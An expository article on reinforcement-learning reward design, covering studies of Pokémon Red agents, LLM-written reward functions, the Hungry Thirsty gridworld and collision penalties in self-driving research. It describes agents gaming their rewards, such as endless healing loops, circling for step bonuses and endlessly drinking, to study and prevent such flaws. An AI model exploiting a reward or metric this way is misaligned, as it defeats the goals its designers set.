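Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, combined one-time and repeatable rewards in a 1996 Game Boy game. The player explores a large world and trains creatures to fight. The agent presses one of seven buttons at each step. It has to beat Brock, the first of the game's "gym leaders", cross a cave called Mt. Moon, reach Cerulean City and complete several tasks there, which takes it through about a fifth of the game. An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 steps, and each completed event adds 2,048. The reward has four terms:

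- 2 points for each event, such as an important battle or a step in the story.
- 0.005 points for each map square the agent has not yet visited in that episode.
- 2.5 points times the fraction of its health that a creature regains, added up over the party.
- 0.5 points per level of the party's combined levels up to 22, and 0.125 per level above that.

Pleines and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. They then removed or rescaled individual reward terms and tried starting creatures other than Squirtle, which the baseline agent uses. Each row below averages five training runs, and many of the averages have large standard deviations.

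| Agent | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Events | Heals | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99% | 85% | 52 | 13 | 4,275 |
| No reward for new squares | 0% | 0% | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Ten times the reward for new squares | 4% | 0% | 16 | 0 | 3,284 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 58 | 12 | 4,560 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 43 | 1 | 5,637 |
| Bulbasaur as first creature | 95% | 0% | 30 | 399 | 2,283 |
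| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 37 | 9 | 4,787 |

Without the reward for new squares, the agent barely left its starting area. When that reward was ten times larger, the agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for exploring. An event gives as much reward as 400 new squares at the original setting, but only as much as 40 at the higher one. At the higher setting, a battle that takes more than 40 steps therefore gives less reward than walking onto a new square at every step, at least in the short run.

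Even under the tenfold reward, avoiding battles earned less in total than the baseline agent's policy would have. The agent completed about 35 fewer events than the baseline, which left it about 72,000 fewer steps to explore, and it visited about 1,000 fewer squares. Under the same reward, the baseline agent would score about 50 more points for squares and 71 more for events. Avoiding battles may still have been the best policy once rewards are discounted, since the γ of 0.997 reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to 5% of its value. If it was not, the algorithm missed a better policy.

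The healing reward is the one an agent can earn repeatedly. It rewards health gained and doesn't penalize health lost, so an agent gains reward by getting hurt and recovering. Restoring one creature from almost no health earns up to 2.5 points, more than an event does. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and the agent learned to fight wild Zubats, which drain health back, in nearly endless battles. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre for more reward. With three other set-ups, the agent in at least one run in five fought wild creatures near the home town and used the player's mother to heal.

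Without the healing reward, the agent stopped visiting healing centres, which also set where a player restarts after the whole party faints. Its party fainted nine or ten times per episode, and each time the agent had to walk back from home. The share of baseline agents that beat Misty, the second gym leader, fell from 27% to 7%. A matching penalty for lost health would have cancelled the gain from the cycle while keeping some reward for healing, but Pleines and colleagues did not test one.

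Agents trained without the level reward reached an average of 4.6 of the seven milestones, the most of any ablation, compared with 4.2 for the baseline. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The strongest creature reached about the same level with or without the reward, but the average party shrank from 3.5 creatures to 1.6, probably because catching a creature no longer earned a reward.

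In a variant that lets the agent choose its first creature, the one-time event reward affected its route. The agent consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the better choice against Brock. The agent gets the reward as soon as it chooses, and Squirtle is one button press farther away than Charmander and Bulbasaur two. At γ = 0.997, delaying a 2-point event by one step reduces its value by 0.006 points. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, so the 2 points for that event are worth less than 0.0003 at the start. Taking the nearest creature may well be optimal under the discounted reward. The agent also often skipped Misty, whose gym badge gives the same 2 points as an optional event such as collecting a potion from a bystander.

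Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents trained on this game with heavy shaping still often degenerate into repeated actions, pointless menu use or aimless wandering. Their system adds explicit measures against loops and repeated button presses.

### Paying for a milestone or for every step

An agent can also collect a bonus repeatedly if the designer rewards a condition instead of a change. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents that work from images, gives a formula for the number of rewards. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal at step t of a T-step episode and the subgoal stays complete. The agent receives a reward for the change once, but it receives a reward for the condition T − t + 1 times. For a subgoal completed at step 11 of 100, that is 90 rewards.

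Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found this mistake in reward functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, an agent on a small grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal worth at most 1 point. With no other reward, PPO reached the goal in 2.3% of the last 100 training episodes. With reward functions Claude wrote in a single attempt, it averaged 58%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 47 points.

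One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. With the γ of 0.99 used in training, a loop with three forward moves for every turn has a discounted return of about 0.75 × 0.02/0.01 = 1.5. A direct 17-step route to the goal returns at most 1.15, including its step bonuses. Circling was therefore probably the better policy under this reward.

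Wang and colleagues then let the model revise each function up to three times, using results from short trial runs and warnings about common mistakes. In one example, the first version gave a one-time reward of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. The success rate in the trial run was 29%. The model removed the per-step reward, added rewards for exploring and raised the milestone bonuses, and the rate rose to 67% and then 78%. The final version kept the one-time milestones, dropped the continuing exploration rewards and reached 99%, but after 3,000 episodes of training instead of 500. Because the model also changed several terms at once, the example does not isolate the effect of giving each reward only once.

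Revision raised average success across ten runs to 98% on DoorKey-8×8, and from 31% to 87% on KeyCorridor, a harder task with a key and a locked door. Much of this improvement may have come from better instructions. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the model a full description of the programming interface and advised it from the start to prefer one-time milestones. Its first attempts then averaged 79% and 52% success on the two tasks. Revising from there produced six further changes in success, one for each pairing of three language models with two tasks, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

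Bonuses for reaching milestones don't always help. In a task where the agent has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, the agent trained without bonuses did best, with a 27% success rate. Hand-written bonuses lowered that rate to 18%.

Limiting the total bonus does not guarantee success either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained PPO on DoorKey-8×8 with an extra reward for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows with time, and the agent's extra reward is the fall in the sum of their squares. The agent can drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, but its total from this reward can never exceed the starting sum of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found, for every growth rate used in training, a route to the goal whose total reward exceeded 0.75.

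At the fastest growth rate, nine runs nevertheless produced agents that kept picking up the key. Their average discounted return was −0.94, because the other two needs kept growing. Metoyer also gave agents an action that resets all three needs to zero. PPO then solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and then gone to the goal, so the failures came from PPO not learning that policy. In the configuration where Metoyer tested it, a penalty of 0.1 per use restored success in every run.

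### A penalty that ends exploration

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) used a game in which an invisible path leads across a grid to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path changes every episode, so the agent has to discover it by falling off and remember what it has learned. An episode lasts up to 128 steps, and reaching the goal earns 1 point. Without a penalty, five kinds of neural network with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes.

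The researchers then subtracted 1/128 of a point, about 0.008, for each step off the path. Success fell to zero for all five networks and for a sixth without memory. The agents stopped falling, used all 128 steps and moved at random among safe squares.

Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because falls are avoidable. This is exactly true only for an agent that already knows the path. Even so, exploring remained far better than staying safe. The best networks trained with an exploration bonus lost 0.055 per episode from about seven falls and reached the goal about 60% of the time. But if an inexperienced agent falls ten times per episode, it loses 0.078, and exploring is better than staying safe only if it reaches the goal in more than 8% of episodes. The easiest way for it to improve its return is to stop falling, and after that it has no chance to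 discover that the goal is worth the risk.

The researchers report that no agent without an exploration bonus reached the goal in 20 million steps. In the runs they list with a bonus, the agent first reached it within 10,000 steps. Some of these first successes came after only 337 to 445 steps, before the algorithm had updated the policy, so the bonus cannot have caused them. Untrained agents without the bonus should have reached the goal by chance about as often. Because the researchers counted successes in evaluation episodes, it is safer to conclude that the penalised agents never learned to reach the goal than that they never reached it by chance.

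Two exploration bonuses restored learning. E3B rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, and NovelD mainly rewards first visits to unfamiliar places. Over all steps, the E3B bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty for one fall, while the NovelD bonus averaged only 0.3 times. Yet GatedDeltaNet, one of the stronger networks, reached 58% with E3B and 59% with NovelD. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus does not work by outweighing the penalty.

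A bonus that is smaller than the penalty on an average step can still give exploring a higher total reward over an episode. NovelD adds about 0.0023 per step, or 0.29 over a full episode, while the agents that used it lost only about 0.05 to falls. An agent that stays among familiar squares also misses most of the bonus.

The researchers chose the bonus size by testing several values on the version without a penalty. As they raised E3B's coefficient from 0.003 to 0.01 and 0.03, success rose from 30% to 37% and 48% for a network called RetNet, and from 23% to 28% and 29% for GatedDeltaNet. It did not improve for GRU, an older design. At 0.1, success fell to zero for both RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, though this test used one run each and stopped at 5 million steps. If E3B's unscaled bonus stayed the same size, it would total roughly 9 points over a full episode at that coefficient, while reaching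 the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the collapse may reflect a change in the best policy.

A very small repeatable bonus harmed performance much as the penalty had. In another version of the game, the agents received 0.00078 points each time they returned to a known square. These points can never add up to more than 0.16 after discounting, so reaching the goal remains the better choice. Without an exploration bonus, the networks with memory succeeded only 2% to 7% of the time.

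A comparable penalty in a second game did not stop learning. In this game, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and chooses the matching object at a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a safe state where the agent can avoid the penalty, but their description of the game includes an action that has no effect and carries no penalty. More likely, the agent still learned because a guess at the junction is right half the time, so even a poor agent often receives the reward.

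### Counting events in each episode

A test for a repeatable bonus should record how often each rewarded event occurs per episode, alongside the goal metric. Metoyer classifies an agent as farming if it collects more than five rewarded repeats, but the right threshold depends on the game. Skilled human players of Pokémon Red healed 23 times on average, more than the baseline agent's 13, so 399 heals are cause for concern but a few dozen are not.

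Comparing the training reward with the success rate is a cruder check. Wang and colleagues flagged any reward function with an average reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. This can flag an agent that has started collecting milestones but not yet found the goal, as well as one that keeps repeating a rewarded action. When they turned the flag off, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, although each figure comes from only three runs. Counting how often each rewarded event occurs would distinguish the two cases, because the first agent picks up the key once and the second repeats its action hundreds of times.

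The total count is less informative for one-time bonuses, so the log should record which milestones the agent reached and when. In Pokémon Red, choosing any of the three creatures counts as one event, so the agent's preference for the nearest one shows up only if the log records which creature it chose. The total can also hide that most agents never beat Misty.

When the reward includes a penalty, the designer needs to log both the penalised events and the successes. In the invisible-path game, an agent that never falls but also never succeeds has stopped trying, which the fall count alone wouldn't show. Logging the number of different squares visited helps the designer catch this early, before running 20 million training steps on an agent that stays where it is safe.

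## Four reward constants in the Hungry Thirsty gridworld

A designer who adjusts a bonus until the agent behaves well has tested it with one learning algorithm, one discount factor and perhaps one layout of the task. The bonus may do worse when any of these changes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a gridworld simple enough that they could try thousands of reward functions.

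### The task

Booth and colleagues adapted the Hungry Thirsty task from earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent spends 200 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with a few walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move to a neighbouring square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. At each step, an agent that isn't thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal metric is the number of steps without hunger, so the agent should drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty and walk back to the water.

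The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four constants, written [a, b, c, d], define it completely:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the goal metric, but many other settings have the same best policy. An agent that eats has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on the same step, so a successful meal brings 0.1c + 0.9d on average. If a and b are equal, every step without a meal brings the same reward, a. The episode always lasts 200 steps, so if 0.1c + 0.9d is greater than a, the agent can raise its return only by eating more often. Any difference in results between two reward functions that meet these conditions must therefore come from the learning process.

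### 5,196 reward functions

Booth and colleagues let each constant take nine values: 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1. They left out combinations in which being hungry but not thirsty is at least as rewarding as either state without hunger, because the agent would then do best to stay at the water and drink. They report that 5,196 reward functions remained. (Applied strictly, that rule leaves 3,996 of the 6,561 combinations, so the filter they ran was probably looser.)

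For each reward function, they trained ten agents with Q-learning for 2,000 episodes. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. A reward function's score was the goal metric summed over all training episodes and averaged over the ten agents.

To compare two settings, Booth and colleagues ranked the reward functions by score in each and calculated Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how well two rankings agree. τ is the number of pairs of reward functions that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is A, C, B, two of the three pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. They used a version called τ_b, which corrects for ties.

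| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
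| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A τ of 0.07 means that the two discount factors gave the same order for only about 53.5% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The comparison of algorithms used fewer reward functions, 107, because neural networks take much longer to train. These functions came from the practitioners in the user study below, and all of them have the right optimal policy in easy layouts. DDQN is a variant of DQN. A2C and PPO both adjust the policy directly, which may be why their rankings agreed most closely. For both, the highest-scoring function was the plain goal metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], so none of the practitioners' shaping improved on it.

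### A changed optimum and a slow learner

The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did well at γ = 0.8 and badly at γ = 0.99. In another 1,000 runs at each setting, its agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99. Its *a* and *b* are equal and a meal brings a reward greater than *a*, so it has the same best policy as the goal metric at both discount factors. The agents at 0.99 did not learn that policy in time.

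The likely reason is the effect of initial values that Wiewiora described. If the table of Q-values starts at zero, a common choice, nearly every estimate is too high, because an agent that never eats loses 1 point per step. The discounted sum of those losses over an endless run is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. The learner has to bring its estimates down before the differences between actions become clear. The table has 36 × 4 × 6 = 864 entries, one for each combination of square, bodily state and action, so 400,000 training steps update each entry about 460 times on average. With a learning rate of 0.05, each update removes roughly 0.05 × (1 − γ) of the remaining excess. After that many updates, about 1% of the excess remains at γ = 0.8 and 79% at γ = 0.99.

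With a different reward function, [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], the agent averaged about 50 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99 and 5 at γ = 0.5. The optimal policy does change between these two discount factors. A hungry agent loses 0.05 more per step when it isn't thirsty than when it is, so drinking immediately lowers its reward. The nearest food is five steps from the water, and at γ = 0.5 a meal six steps away counts for only 1/64 of its value. The best policy is then never to drink, and therefore never to eat. At γ = 0.99, the reward from eating easily outweighs the loss from drinking.

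Booth and colleagues call both kinds of result overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but not new data. They define a reward function as overfit to some learning conditions if it does better than an alternative under those conditions but worse over a wider range. The two kinds need different fixes, because training for longer or starting with better estimates might help [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] at γ = 0.99 but not [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] at γ = 0.5.

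### Learning speed and luck

The score covers the whole of training, so the near-zero correlations do not show that the agents' final policies are unrelated. Suppose two reward functions both lead to a policy with 60 steps without hunger per episode, one after 200 episodes and the other after 1,200, and the agents score nothing before then. Their totals are 108,000 and 48,000, although the final agents are equally good. Scoring the whole of training is reasonable for an agent that has to perform while it learns, but a designer who will use only the finished agent needs a separate test of the final policy.

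Luck also affected the rankings. Booth and colleagues selected [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] as an extreme case because over ten runs it had averaged 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the DDQN average fell to about 139,000 and the A2C average rose to about 15,000, so the gap was still large but smaller than the first ten runs suggested.

The same thing happened to the reward functions that seemed best in the sweep. At γ = 0.99, the best function was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], a rescaled goal metric with a constant subtracted. Booth and colleagues then ran it 1,000 times at each of the other discount factors and compared it with the functions that had ranked first there.

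| Setting | Winner on ten runs | Its average over 1,000 runs | Average of [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 44 | 54 |
| γ = 0.5 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 49 | 50 |
| Learning rate 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 38 | 27 |

The averages are steps without hunger per episode. One reward function was at least as good as the nominal winner at all three discount factors, so a designer who chose it would not have needed to retune when γ changed. It lost its advantage only at the higher learning rate. Booth and colleagues report that the local winner was significantly better in 16 of 18 such comparisons. The exceptions were the comparisons at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

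It is hard to tell how much luck lowered the correlations, because Booth and colleagues do not give the natural baseline, which is the τ between two separate batches of ten runs under identical settings. If that were only 0.3, a τ of 0.07 would be much less striking. They also report a p-value of 0.07 for a τ of 0.04, which is puzzling because with 5,196 functions and few ties, a τ that large should be more than four standard errors from zero. They have published their data and code, so someone could check this without training any agents.

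The finding of overfitting does not depend on these coefficients, because the reruns confirm large differences for individual reward functions. The claim that rankings are almost unrelated is less secure. It is based on one small gridworld with a known goal metric, a limitation that Booth and colleagues acknowledge.

### Thirty practitioners

To see whether people make these mistakes, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were doctoral students, all came from four American research universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. They chose the four constants, the algorithm and its settings. Those with the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

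All the available algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants shaped the reward, trying 4.1 different reward functions on average. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward with value iteration, an exact planning method, so that learning speed and luck would not affect the results. They compared each policy's score on the goal metric with that of the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 had a best policy that scored as well when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, rewarded the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts.

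The finding that participants overfitted their rewards to an algorithm is weaker. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of each participant's rewards, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the participant's chosen algorithm. They counted the final reward as overfit if another reward the same person had tried scored more than 20,000 points higher under any of the three, a difference of four steps without hunger per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 met this criterion. But when several rewards are compared under three algorithms, one can easily score higher than the final reward by chance. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted.

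One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is fairly close to the earlier one. The larger scale probably caused most of the drop in score, because large rewards can easily destabilise a neural network's training.

### Why endless drinking was optimal

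Participant 25 ranked the four states from best to worst and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Having neither need got 1, hunger alone got 0.3, thirst alone got −0.35 because it seemed worse than hunger, and having both needs got −1. Each number is a sensible rating of its state considered alone, but Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely.

If an agent that keeps drinking never becomes thirsty, and we ignore discounting, then drinking earns it 0.3 per step. It could instead walk to the food, which is nine steps away in the hardest layout of this participant's 4-by-4 grid.

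- On the way out, the agent still receives 0.3 per step until it becomes thirsty. It reaches the food before that happens with a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%.
- At the food, it eats ten times on average, nine times for a reward of 1 and once for −0.35, on the step when thirst returns. Compared with ten steps of drinking, it gains 9 × 0.7 − 0.65 = 5.65 points.
- On the way back, it is hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1 each. Compared with drinking, it loses 9 × 1.3 = 11.7 points.

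Even a trip that reaches the food therefore leaves the agent about 6 points worse off than drinking. If the agent gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back, it loses points without eating.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on b, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. With the other constants fixed, and successful and failed trips averaged together, regular trips to the food beat endless drinking only if b is below about −0.32 in the hardest layout, or about +0.32 in the easiest, where the food is three steps away. Participant 25 set b to 0.3, which is just low enough in the easiest layout but much too high in the hardest. A designer who tested this reward only with the food nearby would not have noticed the problem.

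Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants weighed up how good each state was in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Participant 23 recognized that a positive b would encourage the agent to collect points at the water, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. By the calculation above, this reward makes trips to the food worthwhile when the food is three steps away but not when it is nine. Booth and colleagues found the same using value iteration.

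Comparing two plans by their returns, as above, catches this kind of mistake without training an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) turns the idea into an aid for designers. A person who knows the task ranks some examples of behaviour, and Kendall's τ_b measures how well that ranking agrees with the ranking by return under the reward function. In a study on the Hungry Thirsty task, 11 practitioners picked reward functions that trained good agents 41% more often when they had access to this number, and 82% of them preferred having it. They were choosing between existing reward functions, which is easier than writing one. The rankings also take work. For a study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand.

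### When to tune by trial and error

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error. When an agent's performance levelled off too low, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. In Knox and colleagues' survey of driving research, all eight teams that described their process had also tuned their rewards by trial and error.

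Knox and colleagues object that the reward function defines the problem, and a designer shouldn't alter a problem to suit one candidate solution. They also give practical reasons. Designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so they may use a reward tuned for short runs on long ones. And if they later compare several algorithms, the one they used while tuning has an unfair advantage.

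They accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune a shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution and doesn't change the problem. A designer may also change the reward after watching an agent and realising that the original idea of success was wrong. For example, a team whose self-driving car brakes violently at every junction might discover that passenger comfort matters to them and add a reward term for it.

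Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study had a fixed goal metric and could choose any reward that helped, so most of their tuning falls under the first of these permitted uses. More than half still submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in some layouts.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox gives similar advice in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* and suggests plotting the agent's return during training, calculated both with and without the shaping rewards. If the shaped return keeps rising while the unshaped return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping.

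There is also a case for tuning the problem definition itself. Some goals combine aims that nobody can balance properly in advance, much as people's innate drives vary in strength and cause trouble when too strong or too weak. A designer may have to try several balances and look at the results to find a good one. This goes further than Knox and colleagues' second exception, because the designer expects from the start to learn the right constants from the agent's behaviour. One weakness is that trial conditions will differ from those of use, as the easy and hard layouts did for participant 25. Another is that tuning can find a good setting only if one exists among the reward functions the designer is willing to consider.

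Overfitting matters when someone retrains the agent with new software, moves it to a new layout or publishes the reward as a benchmark for comparing algorithms. If the finished policy is used unchanged, in the conditions where the designer tested it, it makes no difference that the reward would have worked badly with another algorithm.

### Other tasks, and automated tuning

Booth and colleagues varied the algorithm on a fixed task, whereas Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, varied the task and kept the algorithm fixed. They trained PPO on nine kinds of puzzle from a 2023 planning competition, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They compared eight reward designs with a method that learns directly from preferences between solutions. The sparse design rewards the agent only at the end, according to how many subgoals it has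 achieved.

Averaged over the nine domains, agents with the sparse reward solved 40.4% of problems. Potential-based shaping did slightly better, at 41.6%. Rewarding each change in the number of achieved subgoals gave 39.5%, and versions of these rewards with a penalty per step gave about 39%. The common shaping methods therefore did not consistently beat the sparse reward. Other designs did much worse. Rewarding only new records gave 32.6%, rewarding relative improvement gave 28.1%, and learning from preferences gave 23.5%.

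The best design also depended on the domain. Learning from preferences came last overall, with 6% of the block-stacking problems solved, but it came first in Spanner, a tool-collecting domain, with 81.5%. Based on the published averages, the nine methods rank similarly in block stacking and package delivery (Kendall's τ = 0.74), but their rankings in block stacking and Spanner are barely related (τ = 0.11). With nine methods and three runs of each, these figures are rough. Shuhailo and colleagues limit their conclusions to PPO and these domains.

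Potential-based shaping often led to much longer solutions. The sparse task reward does not penalise length, and without discounting, long and short solutions still earn the same total reward after potential-based shaping is added. A designer who wants short solutions has to penalise length in the task reward.

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for the trial and error, as Wang and colleagues did with Claude Haiku 4.5. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and tests 30 design choices, such as how much feedback to give the model. Only four clearly helped across tasks and methods. Later rounds of revision improved results less, probably because they mostly adjusted the coefficients of a weighted sum.

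The researchers then built a new method by trying 24 combinations of choices on four tasks. It beat the method they had started from, even when they excluded all seven tasks they had used at any point in development. Tuning by trial and error can therefore produce a method that works on new tasks, and a designer can check whether it does by holding some tasks back.

Held-out tasks don't help if the score itself is wrong. Two of the researchers watched 67 trained humanoid agents, and they judged all nine that had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling to be unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained agents.

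## Collision penalties in self-driving research

Comparing plans by their returns exposed the flaw in participant 25's reward in the Hungry Thirsty study. The method also suits driving because, for some pairs of trips, most people agree on which is worse. Knox and colleagues applied it to driving research from 2017 to 2020 in a review that appeared in 2021 and then in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

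In "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving", Knox and colleagues read 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards. Cars gained points for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles, and lost points for changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. The behavior this encourages usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward for the task. Only three of them reported the agents' returns. Without the returns, a reader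 can't tell whether a car drove badly because training failed or because bad driving earned a high return.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

The preference test compares the returns of two episodes when people agree on which is better. If the worse episode has the higher return, the reward function is flawed. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They added up the rewards without discounting because they considered discounting in these papers an aid to training, not part of the goal.

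They could check nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions were impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows their results for six of the nine, including the reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
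| Original CARLA task | at most 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians | about 2,300 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print a return of −516, but the reward formula and their later calculations both imply −2,342.)

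The collision penalty in the roundabout reward looks large but has almost no effect. At the best speed, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second, so it needs only a fifth of a second to recover the 10 points it loses in a collision. The penalty would have to exceed about 660 points to make crashing worse than staying parked. The car also loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, whether or not it moves, so it loses as many points by waiting ten seconds as by colliding.

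*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes how a car that meets a stationary obstacle can get a higher return by hitting it than by waiting behind it, if the penalty for waiting builds up for long enough.

The racing game is one of the seven failures, but Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to the safety standards of real roads. Its reward is the car's speed along the track, and in a game it may be reasonable to prefer driving half a lap and crashing to never starting.

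In every row of the table, completing the trip has the highest return, so a car that can drive safely does best by doing so, even if its reward function fails the test. The flaw matters when the car can't remove all the risk, as in heavy fog, or when a faster style of driving causes more collisions.

### How many kilometres per collision

To find out how much risk a reward function accepts, suppose that a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash. Staying parked is the safe alternative. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

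G(safe) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return of each episode. Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = (G(safe) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

If staying parked is worth 0, success 100 and a crash −300, the break-even success probability is p = 300/400 = 0.75. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked when more than three trips in four succeed.

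Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance. At p = 0.75, the car completes three trips for every crash, and the crash comes halfway through a fourth. The car therefore covers p/(1 − p) + 0.5 = 3.5 route lengths per collision, which is 35 km if the route is 10 km long.

If the car earns a steady g points per kilometre, loses P points in a collision and earns nothing while parked, the indifference point is P/g kilometres per collision. In the example, the car earns 10 points per kilometre and has collected 50 by the halfway point, so a crash return of −300 implies a penalty of 350. Dividing 350 by 10 gives 35 km again. If the designer wants driving to be worthwhile only below one collision per million kilometres, the penalty has to be 10 million points, which makes the crash return −9,999,950.

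Two of the nine reward functions passed the preference test, but under both, driving can outscore refusing the trip even at a very high risk of collision. The indifference point is one collision per 0.11 km for the intersection and one per 1.02 km for the crowd. These figures depend on how the designer scores a refusal to drive. Knox and colleagues assumed that the parked car keeps losing points until its time runs out. If refusing scored 0 instead, the intersection figure would rise to 0.26 km. In the crowd, the car would then do best to refuse every trip, because even a perfect trip loses 31 points.

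For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for the crowd, would allow about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre.

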